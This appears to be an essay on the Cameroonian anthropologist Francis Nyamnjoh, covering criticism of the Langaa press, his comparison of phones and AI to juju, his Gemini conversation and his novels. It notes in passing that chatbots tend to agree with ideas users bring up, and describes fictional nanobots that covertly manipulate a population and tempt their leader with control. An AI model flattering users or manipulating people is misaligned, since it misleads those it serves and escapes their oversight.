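The best evidence of rigorous review covers a small part of Langaa's list. According to African Studies Centre Leiden's *Langaa / ASCL series*, every book in a series the centre ran with Langaa went through double-blind review, in which authors and referees do not know each other's names. The series' 16 titles, published between 2009 and 2018, made up about 3 per cent of Langaa's output in those years. The centre stopped publishing new books with Langaa in 2019 and gave no reason.

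Independent assessments of the press as a whole are scarce. Osha calls it "transformational", but he is Nyamnjoh's friend and works at an institute whose advisory board Nyamnjoh chairs. Ashuntantang wrote favourably about its role in Cameroonian literature, but Langaa published her 2009 study of the subject, and Tande, who interviewed her, is on Langaa's board.

The harshest criticism comes from Bole Butake, one of English-speaking Cameroon's best-known playwrights. In an interview recorded in March 2015 (Nfah-Abbenyi and Butake 2016, *Anglophone Cameroon literature*), he said that he had sent Langaa some plays, but told Nyamnjoh he no longer wanted to publish with it after colleagues told him they had received no contracts and only two free copies. He said he later found out from a student's bibliography that Langaa had published a collection of his plays without his permission, and that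 he had received neither money nor a copy. Langaa does not seem to have answered him publicly, and African Books Collective has continued to list the 2013 collection, *Dance of the Vampires and Six Other Plays*.

Butake called Langaa "a printing press" and said that nobody could find it in Bamenda, that its books came from America, and that a 100-page volume could cost 15,000 francs, about $25 at the time. His interviewer, the writer Juliana Makuchi Nfah-Abbenyi, said Langaa's books sometimes needed editing.

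Some of this criticism is unfair. Fokwang distinguishes a printer, which typesets books at the author's expense, from a publisher, which has an editorial board, a production team and a distribution network, and pays royalties. Butake himself confirmed that authors do not pay Langaa, and it clearly has a board and a distributor. The books probably seemed to come from America because of where its distributors had them printed. Butake also credited Langaa with helping English-language writing in Cameroon flourish.

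The complaint about permission is much more serious, and it bears directly on convivial scholarship. Asked what scholars should do with what they borrow, Nyamnjoh answered that it "need not be returned, but circulated". That is a good rule for ideas, but Butake's plays were his property, and if his account is accurate, the press circulated them against his wishes. A convivial publisher needs contracts at least as much as a commercial one, because authors working with friends and volunteers may find it harder to complain.

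Nyamnjoh defended Langaa's list to Mohan by saying that established publishers, most of them northern, "have their own ideas" about what deserves print. They may turn down scholars whose work is sound. He also denies that publishers and peer reviewers are impartial. He has a point, because a London publisher has to ask who will buy a book on handcarts in Malawi, and a referee who knows little about Malawi may not see why the book matters.

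But this is an argument for choosing better referees, and it means a press like Langaa needs them more. Nyamnjoh says African publishers often receive manuscripts only after foreign ones have turned them down. Some of those rejections will have been prejudiced and others deserved, and someone who knows the subject has to tell which. Fokwang's press tries to do this without simply turning people away. Its board reviews proposals and finds mentors for authors whose work is weak, and authors keep the final say over how they make their arguments. This seems closer to conviviality than either a quick acceptance or an anonymous rejection, though it takes a lot of experts' time.

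### Publishing his own work

Langaa has published many of Nyamnjoh's books, including *#RhodesMustFall* and *Incompleteness*. He helped to found the press and chairs its board, so anyone there who wanted to reject or substantially change one of his manuscripts would have to overrule him. Readers can therefore infer little about the books' quality from the fact that Langaa published them.

Readers have to rely on outsiders' assessments after publication. The Fage & Oliver Prize is good evidence of the quality of *#RhodesMustFall*. Chigudu liked the book too, but complained that it contained so little ethnography. A demanding referee might have raised this while Nyamnjoh could still address it. Outside publishers do not always catch such problems, though. Hansen found similar gaps in *Insiders & Outsiders*, which CODESRIA published jointly with Zed Books in London.

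Nyamnjoh could have published elsewhere, as the Zed book shows, but he had good reasons to choose Langaa. Sending his best work to London would have undermined his call for African scholars to publish in Africa, and a well-known author helps a small press attract other authors. At least one of his Langaa books, *The Postcolonial Turn* (2011), which he edited with the anthropologist René Devisch, belonged to the series with double-blind review. The press could remove most of the doubt about the others by having an editor with no ties to it choose the referees for its chairman's manuscripts, and by stating this in each book.

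## From mobile phones to artificial intelligence

Nyamnjoh wrote his doctorate on broadcasting, which the government in Cameroon used to address people who had little chance to answer. Mobile phones let those people talk to one another. In *Mobile Phones* (2009), Mirjam de Bruijn, Nyamnjoh and Inge Brinkman collected conference papers on how people in Burkina Faso, Cameroon, Ghana, Mali, Sudan and Tanzania were using them.

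One African in fifty used a mobile phone in 2000, and one in three did by 2008. *Mobile Phones*, which Nyamnjoh edited with two colleagues, argues that these figures revealed little about how people adapted phones to their own purposes, or how phones and African societies were changing each other. Nyamnjoh had also written about phones in his fiction, and an excerpt from his novel *Married But Available* comes before the book's introduction. He and the same two colleagues edited a second volume, *Side@Ways*, in 2013.

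The subtitle of the 2009 book calls phones "the new talking drums of everyday Africa". Talking drums imitate the pitch of speech and can carry a message between villages. The editors were therefore comparing the phone with an older African technology rather than with the landline, which most Africans never had. Nyamnjoh later made a bolder comparison, between phones and charms.

### Phones as juju

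Nyamnjoh compared information and communication technologies (ICTs), such as phones and the internet, to juju in *ICTs as Juju* (2020), an essay for Global Dialogue, the magazine of the International Sociological Association. Juju is his general word for the charms, spells and potions that people in West and Central Africa use to extend their powers.

Nyamnjoh's argument starts from the idea that people are incomplete and want to know more, do more and be in more places than their bodies allow. He counts a well-trained body as a person's first juju, but even an athlete meets problems that training cannot solve, so people also use objects. To influence someone far away, a person can buy a phone or ask a specialist to prepare a charm.

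Phones and charms work only as part of a network. A phone needs electricity, a signal and someone to call, and a charm needs an expert to prepare it. Either may fail just when its owner needs it most. Nyamnjoh thinks this should stop people from becoming arrogant about what their tools let them do.

He then argues that phones serve much the same purpose as older charms, which some people call "African electronics". Both make people present in places where they are physically absent. Phones can also draw people's attention away from those around them, as when someone reads messages at dinner. He points out that diviners use both phones and charms. In Cameroon, some summon emigrants on a computer, phone or tablet to answer for the troubles of relatives at home. Marabouts (Muslim healers and diviners) living in Senegal, Mali or Niger advertise phone numbers and travel schedules to clients in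 France, Belgium and Canada.

But juju is unequal, and people with stronger juju have a better chance of controlling other people and events. Nyamnjoh gives the example of drones, whose operators can affect people from a great distance. He also calls the growing power of software designers disturbing.

His most detailed example is spyware, which a hacker installs on a phone remotely. It can read everything on the phone, including messages that were encrypted in transit. It can also switch on the microphone and camera without the owner noticing, so that a phone bought to extend the owner's sight and hearing now extends the hacker's.

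Nyamnjoh quotes a proverb from Chinua Achebe's novel *Arrow of God*: when a little bird dances on the path, its drummer must be in the nearby bush. Likewise, anyone who sees a device behaving strangely should ask who is behind it. Later in the essay, Nyamnjoh compares the makers of spyware to a spirit medium in the bush who drums clients into a frenzy in which they overindulge in full view of others.

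The comparison between spyware and drumming is imperfect because drumming changes how the medium's clients behave, while spyware works best if its victims carry on as normal. Drumming better describes social media feeds, whose designers want to change what people do, often in public.

Artificial intelligence appears in the essay only as one item in a list of modern technologies, between washing machines and nuclear weapons.

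### What he has said about AI

By 2023 Nyamnjoh was giving AI more prominence. In June he delivered the Jensen Memorial Lectures at the Frobenius Institute, an anthropology institute at Goethe University in Frankfurt. In his summary of the series, *Incompleteness, mobility and conviviality*, he asks how African ideas of incompleteness could inform people's "growing ambivalence" about digital technologies, AI in particular, and about migrants seeking opportunities that citizens consider their own.

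Nyamnjoh groups AI with migrants, which reflects his long-held argument that people should accept their dependence on newcomers. People fear being displaced by both. But the argument is stronger for migrants, who gain from being welcomed and may have a right to it. When people welcome an AI system, the main beneficiary may be the company that sells it.

The third lecture, on 19 June, had the same title as the 2020 essay. In its abstract, Nyamnjoh discusses digital technologies in general. He argues that people are present in things and things in people, so neither is a separate, finished object, and he rejects the idea that humans and machines are competing for superiority. He expanded the lecture considerably for the book, *Incompleteness, Mobility and Conviviality* (2024), where it takes up 98 pages, almost as many as the other three lectures together. The phrase "this anxious age of artificial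 intelligence", which appears in the Frobenius Institute's *Publication of the Ad. E. Jensen Lecture 2023*, comes from Mamadou Diawara, the Frankfurt anthropologist who wrote the preface, not from Nyamnjoh.

Nyamnjoh mentioned AI again that October in *Incompleteness as a framework for convivial scholarship and practice in healing* (2024), a lecture to South African psychologists about traditional medicine. He quoted the World Health Organization's suggestion that AI could search data on traditional medicine for practices worth testing scientifically. He called the suggestion "hardly surprising" but did not assess it. He also worried about drug companies turning Indigenous medicine into tablets for profit. AI could make that easier by finding promising remedies in data that healers had supplied.

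Nyamnjoh was more encouraging in the published version of his 2024 keynote on convivial scholarship. He wrote that scholars should emulate the ease with which ChatGPT moves through networks of information, while remaining critical of its limitations. He also discussed plans to revive Lovedale Press, a pioneering South African publisher of isiXhosa books that stopped publishing in 2015. He suggested that those involved should consult AI as well as one another, but did not explain what they should ask it.

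In the same keynote, Nyamnjoh imagined Tutuola's skull courting the princess today. It would study her on social media and dating apps, then borrow whichever body parts suited her tastes. This is close to how advertisers use personal data, but Nyamnjoh drew the fairly gentle lesson that identity is fluid and that technology shapes how people see themselves. He could have made more of the deception, given what happens to the bride.

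His longest published exchange about AI is a conversation with Google's chatbot Gemini on 4 November 2024, which Pan African Visions printed as *The Paradox of Powerful Weakness* (2024). He asked Gemini whether it malfunctioned and whether its malfunctions were programmed. When Gemini replied that it was a work in progress, he asked whether it would be comfortable as a permanent one, and whether that gave it the potential to become all-powerful. He also asked what ideas of power characterised its designer, owner, user and consumer.

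These are good questions, and the last is central to his argument about unequal juju. The answers are less interesting. Gemini replied that its owner probably saw it as an asset for commercial, research or other goals, and Nyamnjoh moved on without asking about Google. Gemini also agreed that there is power in weakness, but this does little to support his theory, because chatbots tend to agree with ideas their users bring up.

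Google's power as Gemini's owner was clearest at the end of the exchange, when Nyamnjoh asked about power in the next day's American election. Gemini declined to discuss it and referred him to Google Search. Google had restricted what the chatbot could say about elections.

Nyamnjoh does not seem to have stated a view on how governments should regulate AI or on whether it could cause a catastrophe. He also does not seem to have discussed alignment, the problem of making AI systems pursue the goals people intend. Autonomous weapons and misuse came up in Gemini's replies during their conversation, but he did not pursue either subject.

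### Dictators and nanobots

Nyamnjoh's novel *Digital Uprising* (2024) is set in Mimboland, the imaginary country of his earlier novels. President Longstay was already in power there in *Souls Forgotten* (2008), which Alice Macdonald reviewed for Pambazuka News, and has now ruled for more than sixty years. According to Pan African Visions' *Nyamnjoh's Digital Uprising* (2024), he relies on both material and mystical means, and the novel opens with him faking his own death to strengthen his control of the country. He does not know that his daughter, Liberté, leads the rebels. Her network of activists, the Liquid Army, organises through social media.

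Nanobots (microscopic robots) first appear as tools for watching and manipulating people. They later nudge the population towards defiance, and Longstay falls. But the nanobots remain, and nobody is sure what they are for. In the distributor's synopsis of *Digital Uprising*, they are sentient and tempt Liberté with the promise of control.

This is more interesting than a story in which social media simply frees people from a dictator, because if nanobots pushed Mimbolanders to rebel, it is unclear how far they chose to. The machines also outlast Longstay, so whoever governs next could have a means of control that he lacked for most of his rule.

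AI is a weapon in *The Gilded Cage Falls* (2026). The Helsinki Notebooks' *The Resilient Voice of Postcolonial African Literature* (2026) describes the ruler, Griddy Hunter-Bounty, as a man who thinks he is complete and uses lethal AI to keep the world at a distance. Wintershawl, who stands for *ubuntu*, makes him see that he is merely alone. AI suits him because it gives him power over people without having to deal with them, which is a sharper point about the technology than any in the 2020 essay. His change of mind is less convincing as a remedy, since few people under a tyrant can count on one.

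### The EthicsLab's work

Nyamnjoh came to lead research on AI through work on health. He and Jantina de Vries, the bioethicist who founded the EthicsLab, hold a grant from Wellcome, a British foundation that funds health research. According to Wellcome's *Incompleteness and the ethics of new and emerging health technologies*, the programme has three main topics: African understandings of personhood and community, the kinds of diversity that matter in bioethics, and whether bioethicists have a duty to be activists. In the acknowledgements to his Frankfurt lectures, Nyamnjoh presents the programme as part of his conversations on convivial scholarship, because it brings health scientists together with researchers in the humanities and social sciences.

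UCT EthicsLab belongs to the university's medical department and is based in the Neuroscience Institute. The lab works with the concepts of incompleteness and conviviality, which it credits to Nyamnjoh's book of Frankfurt lectures. It applies incompleteness to ethics, which it treats as always a work in progress that combines different kinds of knowledge and experience.

By December 2025 the programme had held two retreats on AI, which Anye-Nkwenti Nyamnjoh (2025) described in *Shaping the future of technology ethics from Africa* on the university's news site. "AI as Worldmaking" brought together scholars from Africa and Latin America to compare their regions' experiences of AI and colonialism and to look for ways to resist technologies that extract wealth from both regions. At "AI and the Imagination", writers, artists and literary scholars discussed how AI affects ideas of originality and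 authorship. In August 2026 UCT EthicsLab co-hosted another retreat, on who is responsible when AI causes harm. The lab has also published articles on whether manipulation by AI is always wrong and on whether generative AI is a form of cultural remix or closer to pollution.

Francis Nyamnjoh's ideas clearly influenced this work, but he does not necessarily share every view the group publishes. The December 2025 article, for example, quotes de Vries rather than him. She called ethics "a practice of worldmaking", meaning that people should ask what kind of world a technology helps to create, not just whether it follows a list of rules.

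Anye-Nkwenti Nyamnjoh, who also publishes as Anye Nyamnjoh, is a different scholar who has written more directly about AI ethics than Francis Nyamnjoh. In *Beyond a buzzword* (2025), he asks what people achieve by invoking *ubuntu* in AI ethics. He also gave a seminar on the subject in October 2025. He warns in the abstract (Stellenbosch University, *Ubuntu in AI Ethics*, 2025) that debates often reduce Africa's contribution to this one idea, and that using it uncritically risks tokenism.

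### Does the comparison explain anything?

His question about *ubuntu* can also usefully be asked about juju. Francis Nyamnjoh defines juju as a technology of self-activation and self-extension, which makes a phone juju almost by definition. His list also includes books, electricity and washing machines. A category this broad cannot explain how AI differs from earlier machines, which is most of what people want to know about AI.

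Diviners took up smartphones readily, but accountants and pastors took up phones quickly too, and the simplest explanation for all three groups is that phones are useful. Comparing phones to charms does help to explain the diviners' case, because using both involves no contradiction if they are the same kind of thing.

Nyamnjoh also wants to change whose ideas count as knowledge about technology. MyJoyOnline, a Ghanaian news site, reported that the audience murmured and laughed when he compared juju with modern technology in a keynote at a communication conference at the University of Ghana. He objected to Africans having to learn about information technology from other cultures. He also said that encounters with the West, which had led people to dismiss juju as primitive or satanic, had stunted much of Africa's technological development. The comparison cannot support such a large claim.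 To defend it, he would need to show that the abandoned practices would have led to working technologies.

The comparison does not address whether charms work. A call gets through whether or not the caller believes in phones, and when it fails, a technician can usually find out why. Achille Mbembe, a Cameroonian philosopher who also connects digital technology with older African ideas about objects, is stricter on this point. In a passage quoted in *Dazzled by New Media*, he says that knowledge must pass a methodical process of empirical validation and that anything that does not is at best wisdom.

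In one respect, the comparison with juju fits AI better than it fits phones. Using a large language model is more like consulting a diviner than operating an ordinary appliance, because its developers often cannot explain why it gave a particular answer, and its users learn by trial and error which wording gets results.

But a charm extends the person who uses it, and much of the worry about AI is that it will act on its own. The Cameroonian idea of *djambe* is closer to this worry. In *Decolonizing the Virtual* (2021), Newell and Pype summarise work on the Maka people by Peter Geschiere, an anthropologist and long-term collaborator of Nyamnjoh's. The Maka believe that a being called *djambe* can live in a person's belly. A person needs one, in their view, to persuade others or build authority, but it waits for a chance to take control and devour its host's relatives. The nanobots in *Digital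 Uprising* resemble a *djambe* more than a charm that sometimes fails.

### Who owns the strongest juju?

Ownership is a harder problem for the comparison. Many specialists prepare charms, and a client can take one home, but a few companies run the most powerful AI systems on their own computers. These companies can change or withdraw a system whenever they like and collect what people type into it.

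African studies scholars had raised similar worries about digital technology before chatbots became popular. Newell and Pype report that Victoria Bernal and Peter Bloom were concerned about the power of companies such as Google, Facebook, Apple and Amazon. Bernal added that companies and consumers in richer countries still profit from African minerals, as they did under colonialism. Nyamnjoh ended his 2020 essay more hopefully, claiming that power is not concentrated in a few hands but comes and goes, often without warning. Individual companies do rise and fall, but that helps users little if another large company takes over.

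One reply can be found in his passage on unequal juju. If some juju is stronger and gives its owners control over other people, the comparison does not require power to be evenly spread. An AI company has very strong juju, and its customers have a weaker kind that the company lends them and can take back. As the spyware example shows, a device can also serve someone other than the person holding it.

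This reply shows that the comparison is compatible with a few companies dominating AI, but it doesn't explain why they do. They dominate largely because they can pay for chips, data centres and engineers, and because the law lets them own what they build. A government that wanted to spread the power more widely would have to deal with these causes, and the idea of juju is little help with that.

Nyamnjoh's idea of debt, which he used against Rhodes, is more useful here. AI companies trained their models on the writing of millions of people, most of whom neither agreed to this nor were paid. Nyamnjoh called privatisation and monopolisation dangerous in his 2024 keynote, though he was discussing scholarship, not AI companies. If AI companies followed his rule of circulating what they borrow, they would release their models for anyone to use. They would not necessarily pay the writers, who,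 like Butake, might have preferred to be asked first.
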